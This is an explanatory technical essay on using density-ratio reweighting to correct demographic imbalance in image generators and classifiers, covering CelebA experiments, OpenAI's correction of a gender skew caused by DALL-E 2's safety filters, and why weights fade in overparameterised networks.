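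Training on so little data can make a generator repeat itself. Kim and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, after making some kinds much rarer than others. With a 5 per cent reference set, many of the reweighted generator's images were identical, and its FID was 15.79, against 12.99 for equal weights. Reweighting did better than equal weights when the reference set was half the size of the biased set, with an FID of 4.28 against 7.35. For the faces, they give no separate FID for men and women, so the results don't show whether quality fell most for images of men, as it had in Um and Suh's test.

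Raising the weights to a power below 1, as Shimodaira did, helped only partly. On the object images, the trade-off between FID and balance was nearly linear, and any improvement in FID reduced balance. Another option is to limit how much the classifier can learn, as OpenAI did by deliberately using a weak classifier for DALL-E 2.

### A test where reweighting helped

Ordinary reweighting did better on CelebA's own imbalance in gender and hair colour. The biased set contained 162,770 CelebA photographs in their natural proportions, and the reference set contained 8,140 from a balanced selection. All figures except the FID are percentages, and an even split would put 25 per cent in each group.

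| | Biased set | Generator without reference set | Reference set only | Ordinary reweighting | Noise-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without black hair | 46.5 | 42.8 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| Men without black hair | 29.6 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| Women with black hair | 11.5 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.1 |
| Men with black hair | 12.4 | 14.2 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 21.1 |
| FID | – | 3.55 | 2.82 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

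Reweighting cut the share of women without black hair from 42.8 to 34.6 per cent, raised the shares of both black-haired groups and improved the FID from 3.55 to 2.43. The comparison slightly favours reweighting, because the generator without it was also trained without the reference photographs. Adding them with equal weights would probably have changed the proportions very little, since it lowers the share of women without black hair in the training data only from 46.5 to 45.5 per cent.

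Here, a generator trained on the 8,140 reference photographs alone had a better FID than one trained on the biased set, whereas in the FFHQ tests, training on the reference set alone did worse than equal weights every time. Reweighting that relies mostly on the reference photographs is less harmful when there are enough of them to train a good generator. The generator trained on the reference set alone was also the most balanced of the four, with a discrepancy of 0.083 by the 2020 paper's measure, compared with 0.148 for ordinary reweighting and 0.091 for the noise-dependent method.

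### Weights that depend on the noise

Kim and colleagues fixed this by training the classifier on noisy photographs as well as clean ones. Noise hides the details that identify individual pictures and brings the two distributions closer together, so the classifier is less overconfident. They computed a new weight for each noisy version of a photograph. As the noise increases, many photographs that had almost no weight when clean receive more, and at the highest noise levels nearly all weights are close to 1. In a simple two-dimensional test with known ratios, the method's error over all noise levels was 39 per cent of the error from using the clean-data ratio at every level.

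These noise-dependent weights cannot correct the bias by themselves. When an image is so noisy that it could have come from any photograph in a set that is 80 per cent female, the network minimises its loss by estimating an average over all those photographs, which is four parts women to one part men. Ordinary weights are assigned to the original photographs, so they change this average. Weighting women by 0.625 and men by 2.5 gives equal parts, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. A noise-dependent weight is assigned to the noisy image and is the same whichever photograph the image came from. It changes how much an error on that image matters, but the best estimate is still four to one.

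Kim and colleagues therefore add a correction to the score that the network learns:

corrected target = usual target + ∇ log w(x, t)

Here w(x, t) is the density ratio for noisy image x at noise level t, and ∇ log w is the direction that makes the image more typical of the reference set. Because log w is the log of the target density minus the log of the biased density, adding its gradient to the score of the biased distribution gives the score of the target distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that, with an exact ratio, the full method has the same solution as training on the target distribution.

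They tested the two parts separately on the object pictures. The figures are FIDs for reference sets of three sizes, relative to the biased set.

| Method | 5% reference | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12.99 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Noise-dependent weights only | 13.27 | 8.26 | 7.28 |
| Score correction only | 11.62 | 5.43 | 4.14 |
| Both | 11.51 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

The weights alone made almost no difference, as expected from the argument about averages. Nearly all of the improvement came from the correction, so the successful method still uses a density ratio but gains little from reweighting. It had the lowest FID in every FFHQ test, but with 80 per cent women and the small reference set it scored only slightly better than equal weights (7.10 against 7.29). Each training step took about 30 per cent longer than with ordinary reweighting, but generating images took the same time.

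### When estimators disagree about fairness

An overconfident classifier can also distort measurements of fairness. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, studied models that predict a number, such as a student's grades or an insurance cost. One way to measure such a model's fairness is to estimate how much more likely each prediction is in one group than in the other, then average these ratios. The study applied this measure to 22 prediction models on each of three datasets and compared the fairness rankings that different ratio estimators produced.

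Three estimators, all versions of ordinary logistic regression, gave similar rankings. Two others, which can learn curved relationships, often disagreed with each other. On this measure, the correlations between their rankings were 0.10, −0.58 and −0.67 on the three datasets. A negative correlation means that models ranked as fairer by one estimator tend to be ranked as less fair by the other.

A few extreme probabilities can greatly change the average. With groups of equal size, increasing a classifier's probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 raises the estimated ratio from 999 to 9,999. For one model of local crime rates, 112 probabilities were above 0.999 and the fairness score was 79.78, where 1 indicates no difference between the groups. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced the score to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94.

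Almajed and colleagues then generated groups from two bell curves and moved them apart. The correlation between ordinary logistic regression and one of the flexible versions fell from 0.94 when the groups largely overlapped to −0.12 when they were furthest apart. The widest gap was only 7.6 nats, so estimators can disagree at gaps well below the 20 nats that Rhodes and colleagues reported. Ordinary logistic regression still closely matched the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.96, but the test favoured it because its formula is exactly right for two bell curves of equal width.

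### Steering generation instead

Much of the work on diffusion models in 2025 and 2026 leaves the training data alone and changes how a finished model generates images. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) compares 14 methods, 12 of which need no retraining of the generator. Kim and colleagues had tried a version of this idea by applying their correction during generation instead of training. On the object pictures, its best FID was 12.15, compared with 11.51 for their full method (lower is better), and generation took nearly three times as long.

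*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues, 2026) still uses a density ratio, but calculates it from the generator's output. If a generator produces 80 per cent women and the target is half, the ratios are again 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. At each step, the method applies an attribute classifier to a rough estimate of the finished image, then adjusts the image slightly to raise its expected ratio. This requires ratios for only a few groups, so it avoids comparing whole photographs, but it depends on an accurate attribute classifier.

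In the same paper, Razafindralambo and colleagues steered a generator towards the image features used to calculate FID, and the score fell substantially without clear changes in the images. Viewers may therefore be unable to see a small difference in FID, such as 2.43 against 2.40.

*Debias Anything*, published in October 2026, needs neither labels nor a reference set. The user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a young person". A network already trained to match pictures with text scores how well each unfinished image fits each description. For a batch of ten images with a target of half women and half men, the method assigns five to each group, choosing the assignment that best fits how the images already look. It nudges each image towards its group and recalculates the assignment at every step. A second term encourages unusual images, because steering by group alone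 made all the faces in one example frontal and centred.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method cut the discrepancy for gender from 0.564 to 0.200, for age from 0.752 to 0.206 and for race from 0.558 to 0.195. DiffLens, a competing method that learns from labelled images, did much better on gender and age, at 0.046 and 0.049, but worse on race, at 0.401. These results come from single runs, and d'Audiffret and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from earlier papers.

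Steering can also create new imbalances. When d'Audiffret and colleagues changed how often eyeglasses appeared in generated faces, the gender balance also shifted. Their method has a version of the overlap problem too, because it can only steer towards images that the generator can make. Images of male nurses, which Stable Diffusion rarely produces, remained hard to obtain.

A correction can also weaken when users change a common setting. Most text-to-image models have a guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found that models corrected at one scale drift away from their target at others. Roughly, guidance multiplies each image's probability by its fit to the prompt raised to the power of the scale. Suppose a model associates nursing with women,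 so that pictures of female nurses have a fit of 0.8 and pictures of male nurses 0.4. If the two are equally common without guidance, a scale of 1 gives 67 per cent women and a scale of 3 gives 89 per cent. Their remedy adjusts the guidance so that it favours neither group. Checking a model across scales takes a lot of computation because each combination of prompt, scale and random starting point requires a complete image. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes estimating the results from a simpler model of the generation process.

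## DALL-E 2: repairing a gender skew caused by a safety filter

In 2022, OpenAI used classifier-based weights on the training data for DALL-E 2, a commercial text-to-image model, to correct a skew caused by its own safety filters. The filters had removed a larger share of the images of women than of men. OpenAI had an unusual advantage because it still had the unfiltered dataset and could use it as the reference set.

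### How the filters changed the data

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To remove sexual content and graphic violence, OpenAI trained image classifiers, starting with a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep in each category. People then labelled more of the images that the classifiers had flagged, many of which were harmless, as well as images that the classifiers had missed but that resembled known cases. OpenAI set the final threshold to catch nearly all the images it wanted to remove, accepting many false alarms, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content policy.

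OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, which The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* calls the direct predecessor of DALL-E 2. It trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced more men than women.

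OpenAI suggests two causes of the skew. The original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased.

OpenAI measured the effect on the whole dataset by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent. The filters had used only the images, so the captions provided a separate check on what had been removed.

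These cuts look too small to explain the CEO result. If the two words had been equally common, the share of "woman" in their combined uses would have fallen from 50 to 47.8 per cent. If 30 per cent of the pictures of CEOs had shown women, the same cuts would have lowered that to 28 per cent. Perhaps the filters removed images of women in business settings unusually often, or the model amplified a small change in its data. OpenAI doesn't report how many captions mentioned CEOs or how many images it generated, so the result could also be due to chance.

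### Weighting towards the unfiltered set

OpenAI explains its correction with an example. A dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, so a model trained on them will probably generate too many cats. Multiplying the loss on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each one twice.

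The density ratios are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for cats and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for dogs. Only their relative size affects the balance, so weights of 1 and 2 work equally well. The same ratios also follow from the shares that survive the filter:

weight = share of all images kept / share of that kind of image kept

The filter keeps 37.5 per cent of all the pictures and 25 per cent of the dog pictures, so the weight on each remaining dog picture is again 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5. This is the survey weight from the opening section, except that here the filter determines which pictures are in the sample.

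Real images don't come sorted into kinds, so OpenAI followed Choi and colleagues and weighted each image by a classifier's odds that it came from the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, meaning that such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. Since the filters kept 95 per cent of the whole dataset, a weight of 4 implies that they kept about 24 per cent of images of that kind.

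Correcting the gender skew required giving images captioned "woman" only about 9 per cent more weight than images captioned "man" (0.94 / 0.86 = 1.09), whereas in the most skewed CelebA experiment, images of men needed nine times the weight of images of women. If the filters had changed only the gender balance, the effective sample size would be more than 99 per cent of the filtered set. The weights also depended on everything else the filters had changed, so some could have been much larger, but OpenAI does not report their range.

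### Why the classifier had to be weak

OpenAI limited the classifier because a powerful one might have learned the exact rule that the filters applied. Suppose the unfiltered set has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and the filters leave 860 and 940. A classifier that has learned the rule gives every remaining picture a probability of 1 of passing the filters. By the formula above, each picture then gets a weight of 0.9 / 1 = 0.9, where 0.9 is the share of all pictures kept. Because the weights are all equal, the skew remains.

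A classifier that can recognise only gender still produces useful weights. It cannot distinguish the images of women that the filters would remove from those they would keep, so it gives every image of a woman a weight of 0.9 / 0.86 = 1.047 and every image of a man a weight of 0.9 / 0.94 = 0.957. The weighted totals are then 900 for women and 900 for men.

In the previous section's diffusion-model tests, the classifiers did harm because they were overconfident. Here, even a perfectly accurate classifier would have failed, because the true density ratio is the same for every image that survives a fixed filter. The correction works only at the level of broad kinds of image, some of which the filters removed more often than others.

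OpenAI's classifier was a linear probe on a small version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The probe is a logistic regression on the list of numbers CLIP produces for each image. Such a simple model can pick up broad categories but should remain unsure about individual images. How strong to make it is a matter of judgement, because it has to capture the full skew without reproducing the filter. OpenAI describes no test for finding the right strength.

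### What the keyword check measured

OpenAI continued training the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. The model's output on the biased examples found earlier became much more like the unfiltered model's, but OpenAI published no figures for this comparison.

OpenAI recounted the keywords in the captions, multiplying each occurrence by the weight of its image. It reports that, compared with the unfiltered data, "man" fell by 1 per cent and "woman" rose by 1 per cent. It is unclear whether these two figures are the right way round, because the same sentence gives the reductions before reweighting as 14 per cent for "man" and 6 per cent for "woman", the reverse of what OpenAI reported a few paragraphs earlier. Either way, the ratio of "woman" to "man" was within about 2 per cent of its original value, whereas before the correction it had fallen by 8.5 per cent.

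This is good evidence that the weights rebalanced the dataset by gender. The weights came from images and the check used text, so the two could have disagreed, although CLIP's training on captions makes them less independent. However, the check did not involve a model trained with the weights, so it cannot show how many women DALL-E 2 generated.

Even when the totals for "woman" and "man" are correct, the counts for particular settings can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 captions with "woman" describe women at work, and the filters remove 140 of the 1,000, including 40 of those about work. Weighting the remaining 860 equally restores the total to 1,000, but the 60 remaining captions about work count as only about 70 instead of 100. Results for the CEO prompt depend on counts like this one. OpenAI says that reweighting helped with most of the keywords it checked, but it chose those keywords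 by hand and published figures only for "woman" and "man", with none for words describing race.

### The unfiltered web as a target

OpenAI used the unfiltered web images as its reference set, whereas Choi and colleagues used a gender-balanced one. OpenAI's stated aim was to stop the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and it explicitly left biases in the original data out of scope. If, for example, the unfiltered model drew men for 70 per cent of CEOs and the filtered model for 98 per cent, a perfect correction would bring the figure back to 70 per cent.

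This target has practical advantages. The reference set was very large, so the classifier had far more examples to learn from than in the face experiments. It also came from the same source as the training data, so the classifier couldn't separate the two sets by unrelated differences in source. The company didn't have to decide what share of CEOs should be women, though it did choose to accept the web's proportions.

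The unfiltered set also contains the images that OpenAI wanted to remove. Suppose it has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and that 80 of the women and 20 of the men appear in explicit pictures. A perfect filter would leave 920 women and 980 men, making women 48.4 per cent of the acceptable pictures. Reweighting the remaining pictures to match the unfiltered set raises women's share to 50 per cent. Many people would prefer the even split, but 50 per cent is higher than women's share of the acceptable images on the web.

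### Images that weights cannot restore

Overlap fails for any kind of image that the filters removed completely. The filters were meant to remove explicit images, but they also removed harmless ones by mistake, and those were a loss. If the filters removed every picture of someone in swimwear, including 100 of 1,000 pictures of women and 20 of 1,000 pictures of men, weights could make the remaining 900 and 980 count equally. But the extra weight would go to pictures of women in other clothes, and the model would still have no pictures to learn from of people in swimwear.

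A weak classifier makes such gaps hard to see because it groups the removed images with similar ones that survived the filter. It therefore treats them as uncommon rather than absent, and the weights stay moderate. A stronger classifier would give the removed images a probability close to 1 of coming from the unfiltered set, a sign that the filtered set contains nothing like them. OpenAI still had the removed images and could have checked for this.

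Reweighting may also partly undo the filters. The surviving images that most resemble the removed ones get the highest weights, and some of them may be borderline sexual or violent images that the filters missed. If so, reweighting could increase the number of women in the output partly by giving more weight to sexualised pictures of them. OpenAI does not report whether the reweighted model produced more explicit content than the filtered model without reweighting.

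A news article archived by the AI Incident Database describes the filtering as an attempt to prevent disproportionate harm to women that led to another harm, their erasure.

### OpenAI's later corrections

In July 2022, OpenAI added a correction for prompts that described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. It did this without changing the trained model. The company didn't explain the mechanism, but according to a headline listed by the AI Incident Database, DALL-E 2 added "black" or "female" to some prompts. The new correction aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, whereas the earlier target was the unfiltered web.

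In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds as they were before the change. OpenAI published neither percentage, but the earlier one can have been no more than about 8 per cent, because a twelvefold increase from anything higher would exceed 100 per cent.

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI also changed the filters for DALL-E 3, making the broad ones for sexual and violent images less selective and adding narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. It also addressed the overlap problem more directly than weights can, by restoring images that the earlier filters would have removed.

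Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images, especially of women, in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI does not attribute this to the looser filters. It added another classifier to check the output. When that classifier flagged an image, the system generated a new one while steering away from such content.

ChatGPT also rewrote vague prompts to describe more varied people. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things. OpenAI scored several versions on how closely they followed its guidelines for varied prompts. Changing ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step raised it as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because the second step would have made the system slower.

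### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its replacement, the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI used prompts that did not specify gender or race, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". All figures are percentages.

| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images of men | 86 | 79 |
| Images of white people | 90 | 67 |
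| Images of Black people | 0 | 19 |
| Images of East Asian people | 7 | 2 |
| Prompts giving more than one gender in 20 images | 35 | 46 |

GPT-4o was more varied overall, but East Asian people appeared less often, and more than half of the prompts still produced 20 images of the same gender. DALL-E 3's figure of 86 per cent men differs from the 2023 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's default output as disproportionately female. Different prompts may explain the contrast, since OpenAI based the earlier description partly on early users' requests. OpenAI planned to improve GPT-4o by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and did not mention reweighting.

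OpenAI disclosed less about its 2026 models. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives no results by gender or race and does not describe the training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) confirms that safety classifiers still help filter the training data, but does not mention demographic balance or weights. People were creating 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools by November, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

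Google's disclosures have the same gap. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and its image generators, mentions filtering out pornographic and violent content but not reweighting, and Google left the optional field for other information about data processing blank. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for one of those generators, lists "dataset filtering" and "conditional pre-training" as safety measures without explaining either, and reports no results by race or gender. Developers may still use demographic weights without disclosing them. But both companies filter out the kind of content whose removal caused the skew in 2022, and none of these 2026 documents reports whether the filters affect women and men differently.

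## Deep image classifiers: when the weights stop having an effect

Inaccurate weights caused much of the problem with image generators. With image classifiers, even accurate weights can fail, because a large enough network learns almost the same classifier with or without them.

An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can bring the loss on all its training photographs close to zero. Multiplying a loss that small by a weight changes little. Weights matter mainly when a model has to sacrifice accuracy on common kinds of photograph to do better on rare ones, which an overparameterised network never has to do. Diffusion models usually do face this trade-off when they estimate the score of a very noisy image.

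### The maximum-margin argument

Suppose a classifier learns to recognise blond hair from ten photographs, nine of dark-haired people and one of a blond person. It gives each photograph a score, a·x + b, where x measures how light the hair looks, and predicts blond when the score is above zero. Each dark-haired person has x = −1, and the blond person has x = +1. The boundary between the two predictions is at x = −b/a. The margin m is the score, with its sign reversed for dark-haired people, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. It equals a − b for each dark-haired person and a + b for the blond person.

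The usual loss for such a classifier, the logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^−m), which is very close to e^−m when m is large. If the blond photograph has weight w, the total loss is therefore about

9 · e^−(a − b) + w · e^−(a + b)

For any given a, this is lowest when b = ½ ln(w / 9), which puts the boundary at ln(9 / w) / 2a. With a = 5 and no weighting (w = 1), the boundary is at 0.22, so the classifier labels a person at 0.2 as dark-haired even though they are closer to the blond example. A weight of 9 moves the boundary to 0.

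But a keeps growing past 5 during training, because increasing it lowers the loss on all ten photographs. The unweighted boundary is at 0.11 when a = 10 and at 0.011 when a = 100. It approaches 0, where the weighted boundary already was. With a weight of 81, the boundary also approaches 0, but from the other side.

Classifiers trained with different weights all approach the maximum-margin boundary, which separates the two classes and lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights don't move this boundary. Giving a photograph a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies all land on the same spot, so neither the nearest examples nor the boundary moves. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021)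 gives a formal account for deep networks that can separate their training data.

Because w · e^−m equals e^−(m − ln w), a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500.

Training may take a very long time to get that far. In the example, *a* grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so reaching 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. Whether the weights still affect a finished model therefore depends on when training stopped.

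### Testing the theory on cats and dogs

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cat images from 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect on that number.

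On average, 82 per cent of 17 models trained with different weights agreed on an image's label. Models trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out chance differences. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered little more than changing the random starting point.

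These data were balanced, so the weights had no imbalance to correct. In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed some of the photographs from one class and reduced the weight of the other to compensate. The networks still favoured the class with more photographs, so the weighting did not undo the effect of the removal.

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, and some forms of it restored part of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation did so by penalising large parameters. In the ten-photograph example, a penalty that kept the parameter *a* near 5 would preserve most of the gap between the weighted and unweighted boundaries. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the parameters in this way and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of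 the effect in one type of network, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain exactly why.

They were uneasy about L2 regularisation as a remedy, because the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty. The density ratio gives the correct weight for a group but does not determine the right penalty.

### Blond men in CelebA

In a standard test of unequal performance, a network predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair. Blond men are rare, so a network can score well on average by classifying men as non-blond. Researchers measure worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and hair colour. If the worst group is blond men, one minus this accuracy is the false negative rate for men.

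The counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives the weights that would make the four groups count equally.

| Group | Training photographs | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 0.57 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 0.61 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 1.78 |
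| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 29.3 |

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes with weights in these proportions. The smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4 per cent on the training photographs and 25.6 per cent on new ones. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph had a worst-group error above 60 per cent on new photographs, which is worse than random guessing. Their errors were highest for blond men. Yet their average error was lower than the small networks'.

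Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. Classifying all men as non-blond is wrong for only 1,387 of 68,261. A large network can memorise those few from incidental details of each picture, which don't help it recognise other blond men. Classifying by hair alone may require memorising more photographs, because lighting, hats and intermediate shades make some cases difficult in every group. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, it will favour the one that uses gender.

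To test this explanation, they created 3,000 artificial examples in which a misleading feature matched the correct label 90 per cent of the time. Large weighted models had a worst-group error of about 55 per cent, and the best small one had an error of 28.5 per cent. When they removed the misleading feature or balanced the groups, larger models no longer did worse. They also proved that, in a simplified linear setting with an extreme imbalance, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group.

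### Discarding photographs instead

Subsampling balances the groups by randomly discarding photographs from the larger ones. In CelebA, it keeps 1,387 from each group, which leaves 5,548 photographs, or 3.4 per cent of the training set. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on the subsampled photographs, its worst-group error was 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best weighted network. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent. Weighting had the higher worst-group error even though it keeps every photograph and its effective sample size of about 20,000 should make it much more precise.

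Subsampling works where weighting fails because it changes which examples the network has to fit. After subsampling, classifying all men as non-blond is wrong for half of them, so this shortcut no longer reduces the number of examples the network must memorise. Subsampling can also move the maximum-margin boundary by removing some of the examples nearest to it.

To compare the methods, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each one, ran each combination five times, and chose the best model by its worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. They applied weights by showing the network rare examples more often, which has the same average effect as multiplying the loss. Group DRO, the last method in the table, continually raises the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. The final column shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each method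 lost, averaged over four datasets, without early stopping or strong regularisation.

| Method | CelebA worst-group accuracy | Average over four datasets | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Weighting by class | 82.9 | 76.2 | 6.5 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 | 69.6 | 8.5 |
| Weighting by group | 84.3 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
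| Group DRO | 86.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

With careful tuning, weighting by group was about as good as subsampling by group. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, the average for weighting fell to 66.4 per cent, only 2.3 points above ordinary training, while subsampling still reached 77.3 per cent. Subsampling was also much faster, taking about 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for weighting.

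Discarding data to balance only the classes, which for CelebA means keeping equal numbers of blond and non-blond people regardless of gender, did worse on average than ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this can remove most or all of an already tiny group.

### Early stopping, changing weights and other losses

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines what weights do early in training, before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it did not separate the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

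Their mathematical model shows the same pattern. A classifier trained without weights learns the differences between common classes first, and the delay before it learns the rare ones grows with the imbalance. With suitable weights, it learns all of them at about the same speed, but the final classifier is the same with or without the weights. Stopping early therefore helps because training ends while the weights still have an effect.

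Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that letting the weights change during training doesn't avoid the problem. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training. Their result covers a broad class of methods, including group DRO, and the proof is simplest for a linear model with a squared-error loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each example to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. If the examples are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all of them exactly. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at that set.

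Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues also extended the proof to very wide neural networks and showed that regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. That matches the CelebA result, in which the best weighted network still made errors on the training images.

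The theorem concerns the end result of long training, so it doesn't rule out the gains from early stopping that Idrissi and colleagues measured. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that carefully designed weights can give tighter bounds on a model's error for some kinds of input. The two results are compatible because the 2025 paper analyses statistical error, whereas Zhai and colleagues compare the solutions that training reaches.

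Wang and colleagues proposed changing the loss instead. They attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential form of the usual loss, which turns a weight into a fixed subtraction from the margin. Their alternative loss shrinks more slowly as the margin m grows, for example as 1/m. A weight then rescales the margin, so the weight's influence doesn't fade as margins grow. In the ten-photograph example, the unweighted boundary under this loss settles at 0.35, and a weight of 9 moves it to 0 however long training continues.

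They tested this on a small part of CelebA with only 33 photographs in the smallest group, and on CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs. Weights had little effect with the usual loss but clearly improved accuracy with the new one, which outperformed the usual loss by as much as 9 percentage points. Early stopping closed much of the gap between the two losses.

However, the density ratio may not be the right weight for this loss. In the high-dimensional setting analysed, the guarantee of low error requires a weight close to the cube of the imbalance, which is about 1,000 instead of 10 for a ten-to-one skew. In the CelebA test, squaring the usual weights gave the best results.

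### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Developers now often fine-tune a network already trained on a large general dataset. Reweighting can still matter here because fine-tuning is often short. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their influence, but people usually fine-tune it for three or four.

Longer fine-tuning can erase the benefit of class weights. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a modern image network on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, balancing blond and non-blond people but not gender. Class weights raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to roughly the level of training without balancing. Subsampling by class held up better, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 74.1 per cent. Both methods give blond men the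 same 2.9 per cent of the total weight, so their target distributions can't explain the difference. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few blond men, whose photographs count much more heavily under weighting.

In the same study, larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable balancing method. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, they often did the same or worse. The largest model tested had 101 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. No balancing method was best on every dataset. Subsampling by class, for example, did poorly on a set of bird photographs because it shrank a small group within the larger class.

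A cheaper option is to keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on separate data. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so it often can't fit every example, and the trade-off that gives weights their influence returns. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for the rarer class in a simplified version of this problem:

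weight = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the rarer class's share of the data, r is the number of common examples for each rare one, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight is r when there is plenty of data and δ is close to zero, but it has to be larger when there is little data. If δ reaches 2π, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

They tried the formula on CelebA's label for straight hair, which applies to 21 per cent of the faces, so r is 3.8. They estimated that the network had only three useful features for this task. With 20 photographs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3, which produced a much better result for the worse-off class than a weight of 3.8. In their theory, weighting also has a lower error than subsampling, because a last layer that responds to weights can use all the data. Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse for large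 networks.

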